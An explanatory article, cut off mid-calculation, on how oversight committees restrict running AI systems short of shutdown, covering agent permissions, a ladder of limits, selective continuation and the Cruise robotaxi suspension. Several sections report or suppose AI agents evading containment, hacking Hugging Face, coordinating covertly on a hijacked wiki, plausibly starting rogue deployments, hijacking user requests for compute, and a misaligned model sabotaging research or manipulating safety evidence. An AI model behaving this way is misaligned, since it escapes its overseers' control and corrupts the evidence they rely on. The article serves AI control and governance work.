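# Oversight committees that restrict an AI system while it keeps running

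## What it means to restrict an AI system that stays in operation

Restricting an AI system means limiting what it may do, who may use it or how much it may run, while keeping it in operation. When a system begins to look unsafe, the people responsible for it can restrict it, leave it alone or switch it off. In an AI company, a hospital or a government, this choice may fall to an oversight committee, a group with a defined mandate to decide, or advise on, what an AI system may do.

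Restricting an AI system that stays in operation is related to a more prominent debate about whether companies should sell or even build the strongest AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, reports that some staff want to stop releasing future models to the public and some want to stop training new ones. Neither step would determine what a model already in operation is allowed to do.

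### Models, agents and permissions

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and developers usually produce it by having it learn from data. An AI system is the model together with whatever surrounds it, such as a user interface or a content filter. Both definitions come from the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of an international meeting in May 2026. Most restrictions change the surrounding parts and leave the model as it was. The models at issue are mostly general-purpose ones, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. A system built on such a model can therefore remain useful after a committee forbids some of its uses, unlike a tool with only one use.

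An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) breaks an agent down into a language model (a model that reads and writes text), an objective, tools and credentials. Tools are the operations the agent can call, and credentials are the keys that make other software accept those calls. A permission is the authority to use a given tool on a given thing. If the agent loses the key to a mailbox, it can still plan to send a message, but the mail service will refuse to send it.

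Anthropic, the developer of the AI assistant Claude, lets a business connect Claude to its employees' email. The owner of the business's account can set each permission separately to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". For example, the owner can block Claude from sending mail while letting it continue to search and summarise mail. Employees cannot override the settings, and the settings can only narrow what Claude may do, since Claude never gets more access than the employee already has. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude can read mail without approval by default but needs approval to write or delete.

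Permissions are harder to control in other products, and a committee can withdraw only what the software lets someone withdraw. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). In Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's own computer, they found no setting for revoking access to a folder once the user had granted it. The user had to revoke it through the computer's operating system, if it offered a way, or uninstall the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Among research prototypes, only six of 21 proposed permission systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

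A release decision is a company's decision whether to offer its model to users outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release and gated access among the options. Internal use is a company's use of its own model for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and several later works count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that the public can also use but that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. The wider definition suits the question of restriction better because a company may sell a model to the public while also using it to write code for its successor, and it can limit either use without affecting the other.

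### What counts as a restriction

A measure is a restriction if it limits what a system may do, who may use it or how much it may run, and if the system stays in operation under the limit. People easily confuse this with several neighbouring measures. Here is what each would do to an email assistant:

| Measure | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|
| Restriction | It goes on reading and summarising mail but can no longer send any. |
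| Suspension | It stops, or stops doing one job, until its developer has repaired a stated fault. |
| Shutdown | It stops altogether, for an indefinite time. |
| Withholding release | The developer's staff use it and customers never get it. |
| Pausing the training of a successor | It works exactly as before, while work on the next model stops. |
| Retraining | It keeps its permission to send, and the developer trains it to send more carefully. |

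There are many steps between full operation and shutdown. The *Singapore Consensus* advises developers to build in a graduated series, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it. A suspension can be either a restriction or a shutdown, depending on how much of the system stops. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it has made errors. The tool still reads the other scans, so for the hospital as a whole both measures are restrictions.

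Withholding a model from release keeps outsiders from using it but may not limit the company's own use, which can be heavy. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" in the later stages of development.

Pausing training delays a future model but does not restrict the models already in use. For example, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of learning from data, for a recent model so that it could improve security. Restricting a current model can also delay a future one. If the current model does much of the research for the next, barring it from research will slow the next model's development even if nobody pauses training.

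Restriction limits what an AI system does without changing the model itself, as retraining would. The *Singapore Consensus* uses "alignment" for creating or modifying an AI so that it behaves as intended, and "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Restriction is a form of control. The difference matters most when the developer has stopped trusting the model. For example, a block enforced by the mail service holds even if the model tries to send mail, whereas retraining protects people only if it worked. A written instruction not to send mail is also a restriction, because it limits a running system, but it is a weak one because it depends on the model's compliance. Michael and Roesner's classification puts permission systems that rely on the agent's best efforts under "no known enforcement mechanism".

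### Two hard cases

A company that withdraws a model from customers but keeps it running for staff has restricted the model under the definition, because it has limited who may use a system in operation. If customers never had access, keeping the model internal is a release decision rather than a restriction.

A model that only staff can use may still be dangerous. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues explain that staff use can be riskier than public use because the model may be doing AI research inside the company. If it has bad goals or an attacker has tampered with it, it could distort safety research, slip weaknesses into code or poison the data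 that trains its successors. A committee that restricts a model to staff therefore still has to decide what the model may do for them. Charnock and colleagues give examples of internal uses that a company might prohibit, including putting code into service without a human and altering the model's own weights, the numbers that training has set.

A series of sensible restrictions can leave a model running but of no use to anyone, because almost every useful action is forbidden. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* describes a coding agent whose access key let it use about 40 tools, 16 of which could write, in every code repository its user could reach. A read-only key for one repository would have prevented the attack that the paper discusses. But it would also have blocked the user's next task, repairing a failing build, which requires writing code, and the task after that might need another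 repository.

An AI system that still runs but has lost most of its usefulness counts as restricted rather than shut down, because the definition depends on whether the system operates, not on how useful it is. People still read and act on the text a running model produces, so some of the risk remains, and calling the model "shut down" would hide that. Its operators can also watch it and restore permissions one at a time. Its users, however, have lost nearly as much as they would in a shutdown, so the committee cannot claim to have preserved the system's benefits merely because it is still running.

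### The committee and its neighbours

A committee that meets every week, or even every day, cannot approve each email an agent wants to send. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a person who must approve each action a "gate", and a person who watches and can step in while the system runs by default a "switch". An oversight committee mostly works in a third way they describe, in which people set the range of permitted actions in advance, see how the system behaves, and revise the range. Their example is a self-driving car. Nobody can approve or veto emergency braking in time, but somebody can adjust how sensitive the brakes are.

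Individual approvers have a different weakness, which is fatigue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each decision the strongest but slowest form of human involvement, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. People who see the same prompt all day stop reading it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both named this approval fatigue as a central vulnerability of their field.

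Automatic safeguards are fast enough to check every action. In Claude's Auto mode, actions run without asking the user unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users may not know whether their own approval is required or an automated check can approve an action for them. Michael and Roesner had set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them, apparently because a language model had approved the step on their behalf. These safeguards apply rules, but people must still judge whether the rules are good, and a committee exists to make that kind of judgment.

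Some committees only advise and lack binding power, the authority to give an order that management must carry out. The expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* is one example, although it advised on a document rather than an AI system. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its members, who gave technical feedback, but the writing team kept full discretion over the text. A company safety board with the same standing could tell management that a system is dangerous, and management could still leave it running. A committee's name does not show whether it has binding power, so each committee that AI companies have set up needs to be checked.

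### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which laws and company policies tend to conflate. Control covers the technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Drawing on research on company boards, they describe control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means observing and judging, either after the event or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control.

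Oversight alone is sometimes enough, as when a bank discovers a fraud in time to reverse the payment. But nobody can unsend a confidential email, so a review after it is sent comes too late for the person it harmed.

A committee exercises oversight when it reads an incident report. Its order to block sending becomes control only when someone changes the setting. That may not happen, because management can decline or the software may have no such setting, as with folder access in Claude Cowork. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

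Definitions of human oversight vary. Gaube and colleagues, like Baum and Laux, include the ability to intervene, and so does the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. A narrower definition that leaves out this ability is more useful for judging a committee, because a committee can have full knowledge of a system and no power over it, or the reverse.

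The committee needs supervision too. Manheim and Homewood want regular reviews of the oversight arrangements that compare anticipated errors with unanticipated ones. Baum and Laux add a reason to give an outsider part of this job: people who help run a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it. Committee members whose own work depends on the system have much the same problem.

The committee has to decide what to forbid, for how long, and what evidence would change its mind. An assistant that is forbidden to send email can't build a record of sending it well, so the committee has to decide at the start what other evidence would count, such as a month of drafts that an employee has read and corrected before sending them.

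## The restrictions available short of shutdown

A committee that wants to restrict a running AI system can choose from roughly nine kinds of measure, from closer logging to suspending one use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of such measures for companies that develop the most capable models. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where teams plan in advance how they will contain an incident. The list has five groups: limits on who may use a model, limits on how often they may use it, limits on its abilities or features, limits on what people may use it for, and shutdown. A company can combine these, for example by letting only outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task). For cases where harm would spread faster than people could meet, it can also set a trigger, an event or measurement fixed in advance that brings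 a restriction into force.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the list with two invented cases. In one, a company raises the number of prompts users can send its model each hour. This makes agents built on the model practical for the first time, and journalists discover that some are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the lower cap but exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other safeguards. In the other, a company considers the same kind of exemption but rejects it because attackers could take over the exempt accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone until it has fixed the fault.

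The 2023 list does not apply to open-weight models, because a developer cannot restrict copies that other people download and run. It also has only two entries on agents, one for tools and one for autonomy. A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that the measures need thresholds, logging and continuous monitoring.

The companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets out ten principles, three of which bear directly on restrictions. Least privilege means an agent has only the permissions its current task requires. Interruptibility means people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent cannot tamper with the controls they use to do this. Human oversight means people make decisions at defined points, which they choose based on how risky and reversible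 an action is.

### The ladder, from lightest to heaviest

The order below is approximate. A severe rate limit can cost users more than the loss of a tool they rarely need.

Closer logging means recording more of what the system does, including the tools it calls and the results it gets. Logging doesn't limit the system, so it doesn't meet the definition of a restriction, but it belongs on the ladder because people can't tell whether any heavier limit is working without it. The system stays as useful as before, though closer logging takes storage and staff time and reduces privacy. Google, whose guidance the *Singapore Consensus* cites, warns that logs may contain users' inputs and need protection themselves.

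Rate and volume limits cap how much a system does in a given time, such as prompts per hour or emails per day. They keep a failure small while people investigate. They do little against harm that takes only one action, such as an email that discloses a trade secret. They hinder heavy users most. In the invented case of the hourly cap, the original limit made agents nearly useless because they ran out of prompts a few minutes into each hour.

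A committee can restrict who uses the system with a blocklist, which bars named users, or an allowlist, which admits only named ones. These lists suit cases of misuse by people the company can identify. Identifying them is harder when they reach the model through another firm's app. Both lists cut off excluded users entirely without affecting anyone else's use. But if the problem is the system's own behaviour, approved users will encounter it too.

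A company can also block subjects or abilities, for example by filtering out code that looks like malware or switching off fine-tuning. A malware filter will probably also stop some legitimate work, such as a security researcher's. O'Brien and colleagues list training among the ways to remove a dangerous ability, but they note that one common method only steers the model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the ability in place. A committee should therefore ask whether a proposed training method removes the ability.

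Removing tools, network access or credentials prevents a whole class of actions, whatever text the model produces, but the system can no longer do any task that needs what was removed. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access and can edit files only in the workspace it is using. The type of credential also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, found that fixed keys tend to cover a whole account or service and that people revoke them by hand and irregularly. Short-lived keys expire automatically. The review also warns that connecting a new tool can expand an agent's powers without any change to its code, and recommends fresh approval each time.

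An agent that needs human approval for listed actions keeps its tools but pauses before taking those actions. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, suggests requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions and for any others the user has named. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, required a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

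Requiring approval can restrict an agent less than removing a tool. It ranks higher here because it takes people's attention every day, and the approval fatigue described earlier can make it worthless. More informative approval requests help. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the exact operation, the data it touches and the sources that influenced it, and letting the approver narrow or edit the action as well as allow or refuse it.

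A committee can limit communication between copies when a company runs many copies of a model at once, or when agents start other agents to help them. Errors can pass from one agent to the next, and agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Anthropic's Managed Agents service caps how many agents may run at once in a session and how far down a chain they may delegate work, and it keeps the helpers' working information separate. Copies that cannot share findings will repeat one another's work, which makes large jobs slower and more expensive. The *Singapore Consensus* counts such limits among the newest areas of agent governance, and there is less experience with them than with permissions.

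A committee can confine a system to one task or place by listing what the system may do and forbidding the rest, whereas the usual approach is to list only what is forbidden. Confinement covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, but it also gives up most of the value of a general-purpose system, at least until the committee widens the list. The committee can do this gradually, much as medical regulators approve some treatments in stages.

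Suspending one use stops all of its harms and benefits. Its users then need a fallback, such as a simpler system or human staff, which O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to arrange in advance.

The table shows who has to act for each measure and how quickly they can undo it. The division of work mostly follows the *Singapore Consensus*. The times are rough estimates for the technical change alone.

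| Restriction | Who carries it out | How fast they can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | The agent's developer builds the logs; the organisation using the agent sets the level of detail | Minutes |
| Rate and volume limits | Whoever runs the service | Minutes |
| Limits on users | The company that grants access | Minutes, or days if it must verify identities |
| Blocked subjects or abilities | The model's developer | Minutes for a filter, much longer for retraining |
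| Removal of tools, network or credentials | The organisation using the agent, with its cloud provider | Minutes for a setting, longer for new keys |
| Approval of listed actions | The developer builds the pause; the organisation chooses the actions and approvers | Minutes |
| Limits between copies | Whoever runs the software that hands out tasks | Minutes to hours |
| Confinement | The organisation using the agent, with its cloud provider | Minutes, though usually in stages |
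| Suspension of one use | Whoever runs that use | Hours or days, because someone must sort out interrupted work |

Deciding to reverse a measure usually takes far longer than reversing it. In the invented case, removing the hourly cap would have taken minutes, but the company spent months on the investigation that justified the removal.

### Stopping only the actions that depend on a problem

Under selective continuation, the software holds a questionable action and whatever depends on it, while the agent continues the rest of its work.

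Suppose a shop's agent is dealing with a complaint about a faulty coffee machine. The shop has a standing rule, meaning a restriction it adopted in advance, that a person must approve any refund above $200. The agent plans six actions:

| Planned action | What it depends on | What happens at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | Nothing | Runs |
| 2. Refund the customer $400 | Action 1 | Held for approval |
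| 3. Email the customer that the shop has paid $400 | Action 2 | Waits |
| 4. Enter the refund in the accounts | Action 2 | Waits |
| 5. Report the fault to the manufacturer | Action 1 | Runs |
| 6. Answer another customer's question about delivery | Nothing | Runs |

The software first records what each action depends on. When it reaches the refund, it applies the standing rule and holds action 2, along with actions 3 and 4, which depend on it. The agent completes actions 1, 5 and 6 in the meantime.

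An employee then approves a smaller refund of $250, but the approval does not start the payment directly. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, human approval updates the system's records, and the software then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* (2026) similarly sends an approved action back through all the checks, because permissions may have changed while it waited. If nobody answers in time, that system refuses the action.

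After the payment goes through, the software compares what happened with what the employee approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, a method for this step that lets later work continue only if the actual changes match the approval. In a test on twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Finally, the software checks the waiting actions. The email still promises $400, so the agent has to rewrite it. If a committee had barred the agent from emailing customers in the meantime, the software would block the email even though the refund was in order. The employee could not lift the committee's ban by approving the message. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) lets users revise their own limits, such as a price cap, but does not let their approval override a prohibition set by the business. Only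 the approvals that a change affects have to be renewed, which should reduce approval fatigue.

Some actions have more than one source of support. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, gives an example with three actions. A needs one piece of evidence, B can rely on either that piece or another, and C needs neither. If the first piece turns out to be wrong, only A has to stop.

*SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) compared several responses to a fault in 288 simulated runs covering energy management in factories, bank payments and insurance claims. Full suspension let no unsafe action through, but it also completed none of the safe work that the fault had not affected. Roy's selective method completed about 96% of that work, and the unsafe actions it let through made up 0.66% to 0.94% of all proposed actions. That share rose to 11% to 12% when a fixed area around the fault was isolated instead, because problems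 reached actions outside the area.

Seven bad actions in a thousand might be tolerable for small refunds but not for medical records, so a committee cannot make the choice from the figures alone. The selective method also contained the fault only slightly better than the simpler method of re-evaluating every policy, with unsafe rates of 0.66% and 0.67% in the factory runs. Roy's method had a clearer advantage when restoring permissions afterwards, doing so too early at a rate of 0.93%, compared with 5.22% for full re-evaluation. These results assume accurate records of what depends on what. Roy generated those records for the simulation, but a real organisation would have to compile and maintain them.

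An agent may not reliably work out for itself which actions to stop. Abouzahra tested three small open-weight models on 350 scenarios, with three different sets of instructions. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions they should have withdrawn, and they never correctly resumed one. Leading models are far more capable and may do much better, but a limit enforced outside the model, like the mail block described earlier, is still more dependable. In a check of the test environment, a scripted agent that tried to carry out every action broke the rules in all 30 scenarios without an external gate, and in none with one. However, the gate had perfect information about the simulated world, which no real gate will have.

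Abouzahra's rules also make restrictions easier to tighten than to loosen. The agent must obey an instruction to stop even if its source is poorly verified, but must never accept new permissions on the same basis. A false alarm can therefore interrupt useful work. That seems a good tradeoff where interruptions do little harm, but a poor one where people depend on the system from minute to minute.

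### A real ladder: Cruise in San Francisco

In 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed two increasingly severe restrictions of this kind on Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. On 10 August another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to run driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. According to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*, two Cruise cars crashed on the night of 17 August. One, carrying a passenger, had entered a junction on a green light when an emergency vehicle hit it. The passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise described as not severe. The other car, which was empty, collided with another vehicle.

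The next day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet immediately (Fox Business, *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*). Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The limit was to last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken corrective action. The DMV also said it could suspend or revoke the company's permits if it found an unreasonable risk to the public.

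Halving the fleet could be expected to halve the number of crashes, roughly, if the remaining cars drove as much and crashed as often as before, but it did not make any car drive better. It was a reasonable temporary measure because there was still little evidence. Cruise said that buildings had hidden the emergency vehicle, which was travelling in the oncoming lane, and that its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in the first seven months of the year. Given these claims, two crashes in one night were enough to justify an investigation but were weak evidence of how safe the cars were overall.

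On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for public service, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds for the suspension but does not describe the crash. The grounds were that the vehicles' performance showed they were not safe for public operation, that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology, and that the company's conduct had made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

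The regulator moved from a partial limit to a suspension once it had findings rather than open questions, including one about the company's honesty. This matters for any restriction that relies on the operator's own reports. A regulator can tolerate uncertainty about a fleet while a trustworthy company helps resolve it, but it has much less reason to do so once it concludes that the company has misrepresented the facts.

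Even the October order suspended only Cruise's driverless operation. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, a person on board who can take over. The order set no end date, but the DMV gave Cruise the steps it would have to complete to apply for reinstatement. Cruise then went further than the order required. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported on 27 October that it had taken all its driverless cars off the road.

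The San Francisco City Attorney pointed out in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the two state agencies had overlapping powers over the same cars. Within nine days in August, one agency had expanded Cruise's permission to operate and the other had cut the company's fleet in half. A committee inside a single company may not expect this complication.

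### What makes a restriction usable

A usable restriction is specific, enforceable at a technical point, checkable and reversible.

The August cap on Cruise was specific, since anyone with access to the fleet's records could check whether it exceeded 50 vehicles. The condition for lifting the cap was much vaguer, because "corrective action" could mean almost anything. To write a specific restriction for an agent, a committee needs to know everything the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a full inventory the provider's first task. It covers the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A customer-service agent, for example, may issue refunds, change orders, open support tickets and schedule calls. If a committee ordered it to "stop making changes for customers", its operators would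 have to guess which of these actions the order covered.

Enforcing a restriction requires a place where software can refuse the action. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's output as a proposal, which a separate component must accept or reject whenever the agent tries to use a tool. They identify six places for that component: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent's plan, around an individual tool, at a gateway in front of the tools, in the isolated environment where the agent runs, and in the service that finally receives the request. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to block an action. A mail service, by contrast, can refuse to send any message, but it may receive only a valid key, with no indication that the user asked only for a summary. The review recommends using several of these places together.

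A partial limit that cannot be enforced may turn into a complete one, as happened after the June 2026 government order on Anthropic's models.

A restriction is checkable if somebody can confirm that it held without relying on the system's own account. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent for this reason. The check should cover results as well as permissions. In the coffee-machine example, the records could show a properly approved refund of $250 while the bank had paid out $400. Checks on single actions can also miss a harmful sequence. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be fine, but a committee will usually want to know when an agent does one right after the other.

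Whether a restriction can be reversed depends partly on how people withdraw the permission. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending an agent keeps its records, so investigators can examine them and its operators can return it to service. Deleting a model, one of the shutdown options on the 2023 list, rules out returning it to service.

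Lifting a restriction takes care even when it is technically easy, because the old permissions may no longer fit the work. The agent may also have been halfway through a task, and Roy requires such unfinished tasks to be settled before the agent regains its authority. If a suspension interrupts a bank payment, for instance, someone has to check whether the money left the account, and only then may the agent try again.

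## When restricting is better than stopping

A committee that suspects an AI system of being dangerous has good reason to restrict it instead of stopping it if four premises hold:

1. Stopping is costly, because people and safety research depend on the system and rival companies will not stop theirs.
2. The restriction removes more of the danger than of the benefit.
3. The actions it still allows are not themselves dangerous.
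4. If the committee has misjudged the system, it will notice in time.

The argument needs all four claims. Each is about a particular system at a particular time, so a committee might be right to restrict a customer-service agent and stop a research agent in the same week. The suspicion may be that people are misusing the system or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suspected misalignment is the harder case, and the fictional committee in the scenario *AI 2027* votes on it.

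### What stopping costs

O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to break applications that customers have built on a model, which could lead to deaths in some industries. The harm grows as more people rely on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many others had built on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products use.

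Safety work may depend on the system too. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems before hostile agents can break into them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened.

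Every company can make this argument about every other, and then nobody stops. The companies also have money at stake. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Even committed advocates of stopping accept that rivals matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and they conclude that a halt must cover every country. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government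 to help build a mechanism that could slow the whole field if necessary.

Most of this concerns pausing development, but a committee that stops one running system usually gives up much less. If customers can go back to the previous version, they lose only what the newer version added. Full stops can also be short; for example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were offline for nearly three weeks in 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). So the premise is strongest where no fallback exists, as when a hospital depends on one system, and weak where an older model could quickly take over. But the older model may have the same fault, so someone has to check it first.

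### Whether the danger and the benefit come apart

A restriction is worthwhile if it removes a larger share of the danger than of the benefit. This often seems achievable because a few actions carry most of the danger. A coding agent can do serious damage by deploying unreviewed code, but it may keep most of its value if an engineer has to review the code first. Anthropic took a narrow measure of this kind in 2026. It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents, and briefly paused its own in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

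That example has a drawback. Tests are one way a company finds out whether a model is dangerous, so pausing them removed a source of information as well as a source of harm.

The same ability can make a system both useful and dangerous. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, is valuable to both defenders and attackers. A committee has to either give up the benefit of that ability or accept the risk. Capable systems may also find ways around a limit. Mills reports, citing people familiar with internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, that the companies' strongest unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

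A committee can still restrict a system, but it has to show which harms each restriction prevents and which work it interrupts. The tests of selective continuation described earlier show that restricted actions can be separated well from permitted ones when an organisation knows which actions depend on which, but they don't show that a system actively looking for gaps would stay inside the limits.

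### The dispute over keeping models inside the company

The premise that the permitted actions are safe came into open dispute in November 2026. According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to end public releases but continue training. They would reserve future models this strong for internal use, perhaps while selling outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. Insiders disagree about whether the control problem can be fixed, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

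Restricting a model to internal use has advantages as a safeguard. The company knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can withdraw their access. Criminals cannot sign up to use it. If the main danger is that a stranger will use the model to plan an attack, keeping it inside the company removes most of that danger, as long as nobody steals it.

Anthropic said, as quoted earlier, that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Its spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic's responsibility begins during training and extends to its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that staff may use a model for weeks or months before its release, and that the internal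 version may have wider access or weaker safety filters than the public one.

A misaligned model may be most dangerous when used inside the company that developed it. Besides the sabotage of research and training data described earlier, Anthropic warns in its policy that such a model could manipulate the evidence people use to judge whether its successors are safe. Outsiders are unlikely to catch this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public model misbehaves, the public complains and companies often fix the problem, but internal use produces no such complaints.

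There is some evidence that AI agents still pose a risk in internal use. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The finding does not mean that any agent did this.

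*Risk Reporting* says that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models all require developers to plan for the risks of using their models internally and to report on those risks.

Keeping a model internal therefore protects well against misuse by outsiders but does little about misalignment. For misalignment, Anthropic's policy suggests separating parts of the company's work, reviewing code, monitoring internal use, and gathering evidence that the model could not carry out sabotage unnoticed. Anthropic expects this evidence to be simple at first, while models are too weak for sabotage, and harder to produce later. The same list of permitted actions may therefore be safe for one model but not for its successor.

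### Noticing a mistake in time

Whether a committee can catch its own mistake depends on how fast and how visible the harm is. O'Brien and colleagues recall that a fault in trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012, too fast for any committee to meet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face over several days in 2026, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. A committee that met daily could have stepped in if someone had told it about the hack.

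That condition can easily fail. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) discusses another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it told the public. Moody is not an alarmist, and thinks the word "rogue" wrongly treats software as human. But if a company can take months to disclose an incident, a committee should ask how long the engineers' reports take to reach its meetings.

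People can also examine a system closely and still disagree about what they find. METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, so experts were still debating nearly four months later whether the models had crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

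Automatic triggers can deal with fast harms, and O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one works. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers are suddenly unrelated to users' requests. This exceeds the company's limit of 3%, so access closes automatically for everyone except a small group of essential users. That group still gets unrelated answers, and by five o'clock the security team has established that somebody or something is replacing users' requests with questions about biology. The head of the team orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. Tests later show that one copy of the model, which a user had asked to develop an antiviral drug, had been hijacking the requests to gain computing power.

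The restriction in this story reduced the damage for a few hours while people found out enough to justify stopping the model, but it did not make the model safe. It worked because the fault was obvious to anyone who read the answers. Sabotage of a safety experiment might produce no odd answers, and according to Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed. The fourth premise is hardest to defend in such cases, and a committee that cannot defend it should rely on narrower permissions or stop the model.

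### A simple calculation

Some arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let b be the benefit of running the system in full for some period, say a month. Let L be the loss over that month if the system is dangerous and runs in full, and let p be the probability that it is dangerous. A restriction keeps a share k of the benefit and a share s of the risk. Stopping is worth zero. The committee then has three options:

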